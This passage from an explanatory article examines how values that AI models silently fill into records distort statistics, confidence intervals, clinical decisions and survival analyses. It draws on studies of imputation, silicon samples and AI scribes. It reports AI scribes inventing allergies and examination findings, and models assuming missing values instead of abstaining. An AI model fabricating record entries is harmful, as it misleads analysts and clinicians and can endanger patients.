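| 1,000,000 | 0.48 s | 15 | practically 0% |

An error of 7.2 seconds in average call length may not matter, but the confidence interval for a million records is less than two seconds wide, so it almost certainly excludes the true average. If the company started using the model this year, a comparison with last year's average would show a highly statistically significant change even if call lengths had not changed.

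The National Institute of Statistical Sciences describes the same effect for survey nonresponse. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the variance plus the squared bias. The variance shrinks as the sample grows, so bias makes up a larger part of the total. In this example, a million records with 5% fabricated values have about the same mean squared error as 4,400 randomly chosen records with none.

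Good imputation software doesn't prevent this. In *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*, Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson (2026) simulated data on children in which high values of the outcome were more likely to be missing (missing not at random). The true slope was 1, but multiple imputation gave about 0.94 with both 150 and 1,000 children. The intervals from Rubin's rules contained the true slope 91.5% of the time with 150 children, but only 64.5% of the time with 1,000.

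More data can help if the filled-in values improve as the dataset grows. Näf used a deliberately difficult problem to test a method that fills gaps using the nearest complete records. Coverage was very poor, but it rose from 35% with 1,000 records to 45.5% with 2,000, perhaps because the larger dataset contained closer matches. A language model that processes one document at a time doesn't benefit this way, because its guess about one call doesn't depend on how many others the database holds.

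### Formulas that need the flag

Since the early 1990s, statisticians have been able to calculate a correct standard error from a dataset with only one imputed value for each missing value, but they have to know which values were imputed.

Särndal (1992), in *Methods for estimating the precision of survey estimates*, treats the total variance as the sum of a sampling variance and an imputation variance. Krenzke, Montaquila and Mohadjer, in a paper on business surveys, set out formulas for each part. Applied to the 1,000 calls with gaps filled by the observed average, they give three terms:

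- The ordinary variance that software reports is 161.
- The correction for the spread lost to identical fills is 69.
- The variance from the errors in the fills is 99.

These add up to 329, which again gives the correct 18.1 seconds. The second and third terms use the number of missing values and the spread among the observed ones, so without the flag an analyst can calculate only the first term and gets 12.7 seconds.

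Rao and Shao's method, also from 1992, adapts the jackknife, which estimates a standard error by leaving out one record at a time and seeing how much the result moves. Rao explains the adaptation:

1. Leave out one record.
2. If its value was observed, change every fill to what it would have been without that record. If its value was a fill, leave the other fills alone.
3. Recalculate the average and note how far it moved.
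4. Repeat for every record and combine the squared movements.

Suppose that one observed call was 20 minutes longer than average. Leaving it out lowers the stored average by 1.2 seconds if the fills stay fixed, but by 1.7 seconds if they are updated, because the long call had also raised all 300 fills. The ordinary jackknife keeps the fills fixed and gives a standard error of 12.7 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds from the adjusted jackknife, which updates them.

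Step 2 is impossible without R. Rao states that the completed dataset "must include information on response status for each item", along with the group of records that each fill was based on. Yu and colleagues' variance formula for predictive mean matching, which copies a value from a similar record, also requires knowing which record each value came from.

No formula can replace a flag that marks the filled-in values. Suppose two companies have databases containing the same 1,000 call lengths. One company observed all of them, so its average has a standard error of 15.2 seconds. The other observed 700 and filled in the rest with random draws, so its standard error is 20.0 seconds. A formula that uses only the stored column would give both companies the same standard error, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

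These two methods don't work on a language model's fills, even with the flag. Leaving out an observed call doesn't change what the language model would have written for the missing ones, so the adjusted jackknife makes no adjustment. Särndal's approach relies on the statistical model implied by the imputation method, which nobody can write down for a language model. But an analyst with the flag can at least discard the 300 fills and report the observed average with a standard error of 18.1 seconds.

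### When the interval is too wide

Rubin's rules can also overstate the variance when the imputation and the analysis are uncongenial. For example, the imputer may have used information that the analyst didn't, which makes the imputed values better than the formula accounts for.

Yu and colleagues simulated health records in which errors affected every patient's data but staff had checked only a quarter of the records. An imputation model estimated the true values for the rest. The analysis then used only patients whose exposure, whether checked or imputed, was above a threshold. With the standard imputation model, Rubin's rules gave standard errors that were 39 to 52% too large, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at least 98% of the time. In a real HIV study with a similar design, an alternative method reduced the standard error by about 29%.

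That alternative, which Robins and Wang published in 2000, adds up the variability of the analysis, the uncertainty about the fitted imputation model, and the covariance between the two. Yu and colleagues extended it to common imputation software. In their simulations with 1,000 children, its intervals contained the value that the estimates centred on 94 to 96% of the time, whereas Rubin's rules ranged from 72% to almost 100%. (Part of that range has nothing to do with missing data, since the analysis used a standard-error formula that assumed equal spread at all ages, and in some scenarios the spread was unequal.)

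But the new method didn't help when the fills were biased. In the simulation where high outcomes tended to be missing, its intervals contained the true slope only 64% of the time with 1,000 children, about as often as intervals from Rubin's rules. The method also needs the parameters of the imputation model, so it can't be used on a language model's guesses.

Fabricated values can widen a confidence interval even when the analyst does not apply Rubin's rules. Suppose the average call lasts 16 minutes and an agent records zero for each of the 300 missing lengths. The zeros increase the spread of the column, so the software reports a standard error of 18.8 seconds, slightly more than the 18.1 seconds from the observed calls alone. The stored average is 4.8 minutes too low, or about 15 standard errors, but an analyst who looked only at the interval's width would think it suitably cautious.

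## Does it help if the fabricated values are plausible or accurate?

Many of the fills in the examples so far were crude, such as zeros, averages and random draws, and a language model can often guess better. If a company has only forty transcribed calls, a regression fitted to them reveals little about what frustrates customers, whereas a language model has learned from a vast number of complaints that people dislike paying twice for the same order. Its guesses might even be better than those of good imputation software.

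The argument is strongest when values are missing not at random (MNAR). If the angriest callers refuse recording, the transcribed calls are calmer than the rest, and a method that learns only from them will estimate the missing callers as too calm. A model that has learned from other data what kind of caller refuses could correct for this.

Researchers have tested these claims by deleting known values, openly asking language models to fill the gaps, and comparing the models' values with the deleted ones.

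### Accuracy on public datasets

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* reports the best results for language models. The researchers deleted 5, 10 or 20% of the values in 20 public datasets, more than half of them medical, and in nine artificial ones. They filled the gaps with five language models and six other methods. The table compares the two best language models with MICE, which predicts each column from the others by regression, and missForest, which uses decision trees. Each figure is the typical error as a fraction of the column's range, averaged over the three deletion rates.

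| Method | Public: MCAR | Public: MAR | Public: MNAR | Artificial: MCAR | Artificial: MAR | Artificial: MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| MICE | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| missForest | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The language models performed best on the public datasets, and their lead was largest under MNAR, as expected from the argument. On the artificial datasets, MICE performed best under MCAR and MAR, and all four methods did about equally badly under MNAR.

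The researchers conclude that the advantage doesn't carry over to private data, but they didn't test any. A random generator produced the artificial datasets, and their columns don't stand for anything in the real world.

The models may have memorised the public datasets. The researchers chose these by asking Gemini to name some, on the reasoning that datasets a model can list were probably in its training data. One is the iris flower dataset, which many tutorials reproduce. But a model could also do well by using general relationships learned in training, such as the tendency of blood pressure to rise with age. Neither memorised values nor general relationships help with artificial data, so comparing the public datasets with artificial ones can't show which of the two helped. A real dataset collected after the models' training, with ordinary column names, would have been a better test.

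A dataset's fame doesn't fully explain how well the models do, because conventional methods beat all five language models on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which are just as public. However, the models saw only ten of that dataset's roughly 30 columns at a time. There is also evidence that models can predict results they haven't seen. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that hadn't been published or posted by its training cutoff.

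If a company's call records have never been on the internet, memorised data can't help a model fill them in, but general knowledge might.

### Five million imputed survey answers

The study of public datasets measured how close each fill came to the deleted value, but not whether an analysis of the completed data gave the right answer. Holtdirk and colleagues measured both. Their main comparison used 140 questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey panel run by the Pew Research Center. For each question, they did the following:

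1. They drew 500 respondents who had answered it.
2. They deleted half of the answers in one of five ways. The deletions were random (MCAR), or depended on the respondent's political ideology (MAR) or on the answer itself (MNAR). For MAR and MNAR, they ran one version that hit high values harder and one that hit low values harder.
3. They filled each gap five times, using the respondent's ideology and other demographic details.
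4. They estimated the slope that relates ideology to the answer, and combined the five estimates with Rubin's rules.
5. They checked whether the 95% interval contained the slope calculated from everyone who had answered.

The language models gave a probability for each possible answer, and software drew the filled-in values from those probabilities. Some prompts also contained the real answers of up to 100 similar respondents. The table shows the coverage for two of the six models. "Standard multiple imputation" is predictive mean matching, which copies real answers from similar respondents.

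| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiple imputation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Dropping incomplete records | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b estimated the slope about as accurately as standard multiple imputation did. But its intervals were 16 to 27% narrower and missed the true slope more often. It took about 15 minutes per question on data-centre hardware, while the statistical methods took a few seconds and ran mostly on a laptop. Holtdirk and colleagues tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, and say that larger ones might do better.

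The rows without examples are closest to fabrication, because a model filling in a form usually sees one document and no other records. Coverage in those rows was 0.60 to 0.78. An analyst would have done better to drop the incomplete records than to use the fills.

The one result in the fills' favour came under MNAR, where filling with gpt-oss-120b without examples gave a smaller typical error than dropping the records (0.049 against 0.062). The model's outside knowledge may have helped, but its intervals still missed the true slope 22% of the time.

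These figures may make the fills look worse than they should, because the test deleted a large share of the values (half) and Holtdirk and colleagues chose questions for which MNAR deletions did the most damage. Dropping records also has an advantage here, because a linear slope stays unbiased when missingness depends only on the explanatory variable, as it did under MNAR. But the test also favored the fills, because it filled each gap five times and accounted for the disagreement between the fills. A database with undisclosed imputations has only one fill per gap, and analysts treat it as an observation.

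#### Why accuracy was a poor guide

In the earlier example, 60% of the untranscribed callers were frustrated, 30% neutral and 10% satisfied. A model that always writes "frustrated" is right 60% of the time. A model that draws labels at random with those probabilities is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, but only the random draws give the correct share of frustrated customers.

The same happens with numbers. Because the real value and a random draw both scatter around the best prediction, the draw has twice the expected squared error of the prediction. Ranking methods by squared error, as the study of public datasets does, therefore penalises a method for reproducing the natural spread.

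Holtdirk and colleagues tested TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables rather than text. In the trials they used to tune the methods, coverage was 0.90 when the software drew answers from TabPFN's probabilities and 0.42 when it always took the most likely answer.

They also ranked 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ranking by accuracy correlated at most 0.32 with the rankings by slope error or coverage, although noise in the data would have allowed about 0.6 to 0.7. When values were missing not at random (MNAR), the correlation was around zero or negative. Accuracy was a better guide to slope error and coverage for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

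Fills that matched the overall share of each answer, rather than individual answers, could also give poor coverage. Under MNAR, prompting without examples matched the shares of the deleted answers better than any other method, because it didn't use the unrepresentative answers that remained. It still had some of the lowest coverage. Its fills had roughly the right distribution but the wrong relationship with ideology.

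#### Wide enough, but in the wrong place

Low coverage can mean that intervals are too narrow or centred on the wrong value. To find out which, Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times for two questions, using Qwen3-30B-A3B.

One question was about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With random deletions and 100 examples in the prompt, the estimated slope had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across repetitions. A 95% interval should therefore be about 0.20 wide, and the actual intervals averaged 0.198. But the estimates were on average 0.14 too low, so only 19% of the intervals contained the true slope. With standard multiple imputation, the estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average, and 93% of the intervals contained the true slope.

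On the other question, which asked how often people come across doctored videos or images, the model's estimates were only 0.05 too low and coverage was 96%. The check shows that accounting for the uncertainty properly wouldn't have fixed the bad case, but it doesn't show how common large biases are, because Holtdirk and colleagues deliberately picked one bad case and one good one.

The main comparison suggests that the bias depends on the subject. Across its 14 surveys, the coverage of standard multiple imputation never fell below 0.86. With 100 examples, the lowest coverage was 0.76 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and both models tended to do worst on the surveys about race and about gender and leadership. On a US health survey whose data came out after both models, gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the statistical methods, so it can do well on a survey it hasn't memorised.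 On two German election surveys, however, its coverage was only 0.78.

### Keeping only the answers that runs agree on

A company could try to remove bad guesses by running the model several times and keeping only the answers that most runs agree on. Van Buuren's experiment with reading passages suggests that this filter is weak. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini got 41 of the 400 questions (10.2%) consistently wrong, and the filter would keep all of those answers.

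Van Buuren also looked at 148 questions that clearly depended on the passage. Without it, accuracy on these fell to 0.05, but the most common answer still appeared in 52% of runs on average. Part of this contrast comes from the selection, since a question qualified only if its accuracy fell by at least 0.6 without the passage, which limited accuracy to 0.4 at most. But the selection also lowered agreement, because it required answers to vary without the passage and so excluded questions that consistently got the same wrong answer. The full sample showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

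Entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, worked better as a warning than agreement did. It rose steadily as van Buuren removed more of the passage. With half of the passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for agreement, which still leaves about three quarters unexplained.

### Whole respondents made by a model

Some researchers and companies go further and have a model invent entire survey respondents, known as silicon samples. They describe a person to the model, for example by age, sex and education, and ask it to answer as that person would. The model fills in every answer, so p is 1. They do this openly, but the results show what a model's fills look like in large numbers.

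Models' estimates of the overall share of people giving each answer can be quite accurate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real answers to a US survey and the multi-country World Values Survey. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models came close to the real overall shares for US attitudes.

The answers for individuals were much worse. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, the models picked the right answer 17 to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table.

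Giving the model more information about each person improves accuracy only a little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the same person in 19 new studies. The twins scored 0.75 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the model with no information about the person and 0.63 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones.

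The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would be as accurate. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce the error, because it is bias.

#### Too little variety and too much stereotype

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found the same problem with a newer model, GPT-5.4. When they used it to simulate 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore, it got the averages moderately right but understated how much opinions vary.

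Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In the US survey that Chen and colleagues used, people's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, compared with about 67% in one model's answers. Across the questions, the models typically made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

A model's answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose the real answers have a total variance of 100, of which 1.5 lies between political groups and 98.5 within them. If a model triples the gaps between groups, the variance between them rises ninefold to 13.5. If it also makes the members of each group much more alike, so that the variance within groups falls to 6.6, the total shrinks to about 20 and politics explains 67% of it.

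A language model that is given a person's group may rely on it too much and exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose the true gap is 10 percentage points, 30% of a column's values are selected completely at random and replaced with fabricated ones, and the gap among the fabricated values is 30 points. By the earlier formula for a difference between groups, the stored gap is 16 points. The hot deck instead shrank the union wage gap, because it did not use union membership.

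The groups can also be countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with a survey of 30 European countries and found that averaging the neighbouring countries estimated a country's level better than the language models did.

#### Correct columns, wrong rows

Even if every column has the right distribution, the rows can be combinations of answers that real people don't give. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this with 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They calculated the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, and to the most similar other real one. Their score is the 95th percentile of the first distance divided by the 95th percentile of the second, which focuses on the people whom the simulation represents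 worst. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as good as a fresh sample of real ones.

On the World Values Survey, six language models scored 1.20 to 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real share of respondents who gave it, which ignores all relationships between questions, scored 1.16. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions, scored 1.04. These two methods had the advantage of being fitted to the same respondents used in the test, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the language models' scores.

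Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the language models' answers so that the shares for each question matched the real ones, but the scores improved only to 1.13–1.15. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4, didn't beat the copula either. An analyst who checked each fabricated column separately could find no errors and still misestimate the relationships between columns.

### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy does give a useful guarantee about shares. If a fraction a of the fills in a column of labels are right, the stored share of any label differs from the true share by at most

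p × (1 − a).

If 5% of the moods are fabricated and 90% of those are correct, the share of frustrated customers is off by at most half a percentage point. If 30% are fabricated and 60% of those are correct, it is off by at most 12 points. Accurate fills are good enough for a rough total when few values are fabricated, provided someone has checked their accuracy on records whose values were actually missing.

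Fabricated values that are accurate enough to estimate a total may not be accurate enough for a confidence interval around it. If 30% of 10,000 customers are frustrated, an error of half a percentage point lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 81%. The accuracy guarantee also has to hold within each group before anyone compares groups, and it doesn't cover how mood relates to other columns.

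Predictions can also be useful for ranking options despite their errors. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the GPT-4 study, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. A correlation ignores scale, so it would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the real effect. The published version found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Such predictions can help a researcher choose which of ten messages to test on real people, but the researcher still needs the test to learn how large the effect is.

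Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using language models in sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes under different assumptions about the missing values. An analyst could ask a model how much angrier the unrecorded callers might be, then recalculate the results using several values near the model's answer. The guess would then be a stated assumption that others could dispute.

In all of these uses, somebody knows which values are guesses. Without a flag, filled-in values that are good enough for one purpose can later be used for another. A company might fill in customers' moods to get a rough monthly total, and a year later an analyst might use the same column to test whether frustrated customers cancel more often.

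## What happens to decisions made on records with fabricated fields?

An estimate about many people can survive errors in individual records, because values that are too high can offset values that are too low, but this doesn't protect a decision about one person. If a doctor misses a patient's abnormal blood test, a false alarm for someone else doesn't help that patient. A blank field also often prompts someone to order the test or phone the customer, and filling it removes that prompt.

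Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients. A test result is missing for 2,000 of them, and 200 of those would have an abnormal result.

| What the database holds for the 2,000 | Abnormal results missed | False alarms | Column completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, which staff follow up | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| "Normal" for everyone | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| "Abnormal" for a random 10% | 180 | 180 | 100% |

Filling in "normal" is correct for 90% of these patients, and the clinic's data-quality report shows a complete column, but 200 people with abnormal results no longer appear on any follow-up list. Random fills give the right overall share of abnormal results, so they are better for estimates. They are arguably worse for decisions, because they miss almost as many patients with abnormal results and also alarm 180 healthy patients.

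### When to fill a gap and when to leave it blank

Let q be the chance that a fill is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong fill, and C the cost of checking the true value. Relying on the fill makes sense only if

q × L < C, or equivalently q < C/L.

If a missed abnormal result costs 2,000 and a test costs 50, filling a gap is cheaper than testing only when q, the probability that the fill misses an abnormal result, is below 2.5%. At the clinic q is 10%, so each fill has an expected cost of 200. Filling all 2,000 gaps would cost 400,000 on average, compared with 100,000 for testing instead.

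This assumes the test always finds the true value. If it detected only 80% of abnormal results, it would prevent 80% of the loss, and the threshold would rise to 3.1%.

The size of the loss, L, usually matters more. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives the example of a bleed around the brain, where missing one is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Clinicians with a sparse history therefore investigate more readily, and ask the patient when a decisive fact is missing. If the loss is 100,000 and a check costs 50, skipping the check is worthwhile only if the guess is wrong less than once in 2,000 times.

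Each decision has its own threshold. If another doctor later considers a drug that is dangerous for patients with an abnormal result, L might be 20,000 and the threshold only 0.25%, so even a fill that was safe for the first decision needs a flag.

#### Asking only what could change the decision

Checking a value is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change what happens next. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a system that applies this rule to clinical risk scores. One such score, HEART, sorts patients with chest pain into low risk (0–3 points), moderate risk (4–6) and high risk (7 or more). Suppose a patient has 2 points so far and nobody has recorded troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the system requests the troponin result. If the patient had 0 points, every possible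 total would mean low risk, and the system wouldn't request it.

Vera Zúñiga compared this approach with two others on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six scores. A language model read each note and marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code handled the remaining steps. A simulated clinician answered the questions, either all correctly or with some wrong answers and "don't knows". Cases that a system left undecided counted as incorrect.

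| | Ask about every gap | Ask only what matters | Treat gaps as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per case, perfect clinician | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Correct risk category, perfect clinician | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Risk category too low, perfect clinician | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct risk category, imperfect clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Risk category too low, imperfect clinician | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |

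With an imperfect clinician, treating missing values as normal gave the highest accuracy, because the system rarely asked for them and so rarely received a "don't know" answer. But this approach also put 28 times as many patients in too low a category, so a hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose the most dangerous option.

The 8.5% isn't an estimate for real emergency departments, because Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half of the notes didn't contain enough information to determine the risk category. A second test used 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing values as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports.

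Older models were bad at judging for themselves whether they had enough information. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on cases with missing items, using only scores that each model could explain correctly. When the missing items could change the result, the right answer was "unable to determine". With a plain prompt, accuracy on these cases ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. A physician reviewed 125 errors from runs with step-by-step reasoning and classed 102 as "imputation of missing information", meaning the model had assumed a plausible value and used it to score the patient.

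Encouraging the models to abstain raised Llama's accuracy on the undecidable cases to 86%, but lowered it from 81% to 62% on cases that the known items settled. Newer models may be much better at abstaining when they should. In Vera Zúñiga's test, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 answered too early in only 0.2% of cases, or 2.7% with the imperfect clinician, though the agent could ask questions and use a calculator.

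### The information in a blank

Doctors don't order tests at random, so the absence of a test can be informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe, life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A missing result can therefore be weak evidence that a patient is healthy, which makes "normal" a better guess than it would be for a random patient.

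But a result can also be missing because a patient was too ill to travel or didn't turn up. Suppose the clinic's 2,000 gaps come from two sources:

| Why there is no result | Patients | Abnormal | q if filled as "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor saw no need for the test | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| The patient missed the appointment | 500 | 170 | 34% |

With a threshold of 2.5%, the clinic should test the 500 but not the 1,500. The tests cost 25,000 and the 30 missed results cost 60,000. The total of 85,000 is less than the cost of testing everybody. Once a model has written "normal" in all 2,000 fields, nobody can tell the two groups apart, or distinguish either from the patients who really had a normal result.

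Fabricated test results can also hide a signal from software that predicts illness. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, and that the pattern of missing values may itself carry clinical information. A prediction model can use the fact that a doctor ordered a test as a clue, but only if the database still shows which tests took place.

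### Errors that fall on one group

Filling every gap with the same value can harm one group more than another. Suppose the clinic's patients belong to two groups of 5,000, and 10% of each group would test abnormal, with the same rate among patients whose results are missing. If results are missing for 500 patients in the first group and 1,500 in the second, writing "normal" hides 50 abnormal cases in the first group and 150 in the second. The clinic then overlooks 10% of the abnormal cases in the first group and 30% in the second.

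A model that takes group membership into account can create a different imbalance. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have some condition, and the model fills each missing value with the most likely one for that person's group. It records everyone with a missing value as having the condition in A and as not having it in B. The filled-in values are 60% accurate in both groups, so comparing accuracy by group reveals no problem. But among people with missing values, every healthy person in A gets a false positive, and every person in B who has the condition gets a false negative.

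Models do make such generalisations. In a small pilot study, *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) asked a ChatGPT model who was at greater risk of heart disease. On most neutral prompts, it chose men over women and Black patients over white ones. These choices may describe averages fairly, but they're a poor basis for filling in an individual's record. The study didn't have the model fill in records, so it doesn't show how often a model would fill them in this way.

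Uneven errors can also mislead people who make decisions for whole populations. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) considers a researcher who uses a model to find allergic reactions in the notes of patients on a new antibiotic. If the model misses more reactions among those patients than in the comparison group, the drug will look safer than it is.

### Findings that nobody recorded

AI scribes are the best-documented products that write false entries into records. They listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for a clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error, and at least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

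Many of these errors were omissions or distortions, so 31.3% isn't a fabrication rate. But some of the notes contained fabricated values in fields that affect treatment:

- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- Notes from telephone consultations contained physical examination findings. This happened in ten consultations in which no examination took place.
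- One patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

In a related error, a temperature the patient had taken at home appeared in one note as a clinical measurement, with the value changed to an impossible 13.7°C.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

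The share also depends on the reviewers' instructions. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. When Fox and colleagues told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure was 96.5%. Two clinicians upheld all but one of the 33 confirmed errors they checked. They also thought all 13 errors in their samples that the review had rejected were real, so the strict count is probably too low.

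Clinic staff have reported similar errors. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported seeing hallucinations, including drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking status that nobody had discussed. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), clinicians reported wrong immunisation entries, invented diagnoses and invented billing details.

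A low hallucination rate per sentence can still affect many notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of sentences in model-written notes were hallucinated, and 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if errors occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence.

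There is little evidence that such entries have injured patients. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a cardiology clinic reports that it caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) discusses medical errors and lawsuits as potential consequences. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of British GPs, 52% of those who used scribes considered the errors insignificant or minor.

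These reports may understate the problem because they depend on clinicians noticing errors, and a fabricated but plausible blood pressure is much easier to overlook than a fabricated mention of psychedelic mushrooms. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) found that hallucinations were infrequent, but the clinicians audited their own notes.

### Treatment and survival estimates

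Researchers already study treatments using data that language models extract from medical records. *Enzalutamide Plus ADT for the Treatment of mHSPC* (2026) estimated how long prostate cancer patients survived on a drug, using language models to extract data from the records of 48 Bulgarian hospitals, with manual checks where applicable.

*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) simulated how extraction errors can affect survival analyses. The Cox model, the standard method for survival data, estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers the hazard, the rate at which patients die or relapse. In the simulation, one yes-or-no characteristic raised the hazard by 65%. When it was extracted with 76% accuracy, the estimated increase was only about 28%, and just 3.8% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect.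 Another characteristic lowered the hazard by 30%, but when it was extracted with 84% accuracy, the estimated reduction was 20%. If that characteristic were a treatment, the estimate would understate its benefit by a third.

These errors included misreadings as well as possible fabrications, and one of the four simulated characteristics showed almost no bias. Sondhi also warns that a data vendor's accuracy figures aren't enough to judge the bias, because two extraction systems with identical scores can bias the results differently.

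Extraction can also work well. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, survival curves based on a model's reading of 160 synthetic patient letters were almost identical to the true ones. This is encouraging for overall survival, but it doesn't test estimates of how individual characteristics affect survival, which were the problem in Sondhi's simulation.

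Older research that did not involve AI shows how gaps in a single field can affect survival estimates. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (2019) examined a lung cancer database in which some deaths were missing, so the analysis treated those patients as alive when last seen. This overstated median survival by about half a month for one treatment group. In simulations where the database captured only 63 to 73% of deaths, the error was 2.2 to 3.3 months. A model that wrote "alive" whenever it found no death date could cause the same error.

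One false code can reverse a finding. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models prepared data from a long-running survey. Ministral 3 14B wrote a script that coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The script ran without warnings, but the error changed the estimated income difference associated with economic activity at age 19 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced all six regressions exactly.

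For business records, most of the evidence comes from tests, such as the one with the half-read revenue file. No measured financial loss is reported for that test or for the real coding session with the sixteen invented answers.

### The legal duty of accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay (quoted in Bird & Bird's *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*).

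In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a fabricated date of birth. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for a public figure instead of indicating that it lacked the information, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). noyb said OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the complaint reached a unit of Ireland's data protection authority in January 2025. noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025 about a false statement that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, and still listed it as pending 20 months later.

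Regulators have not yet established how the duty applies to invented statements. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argues that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A value in a customer database would presumably appear factual.

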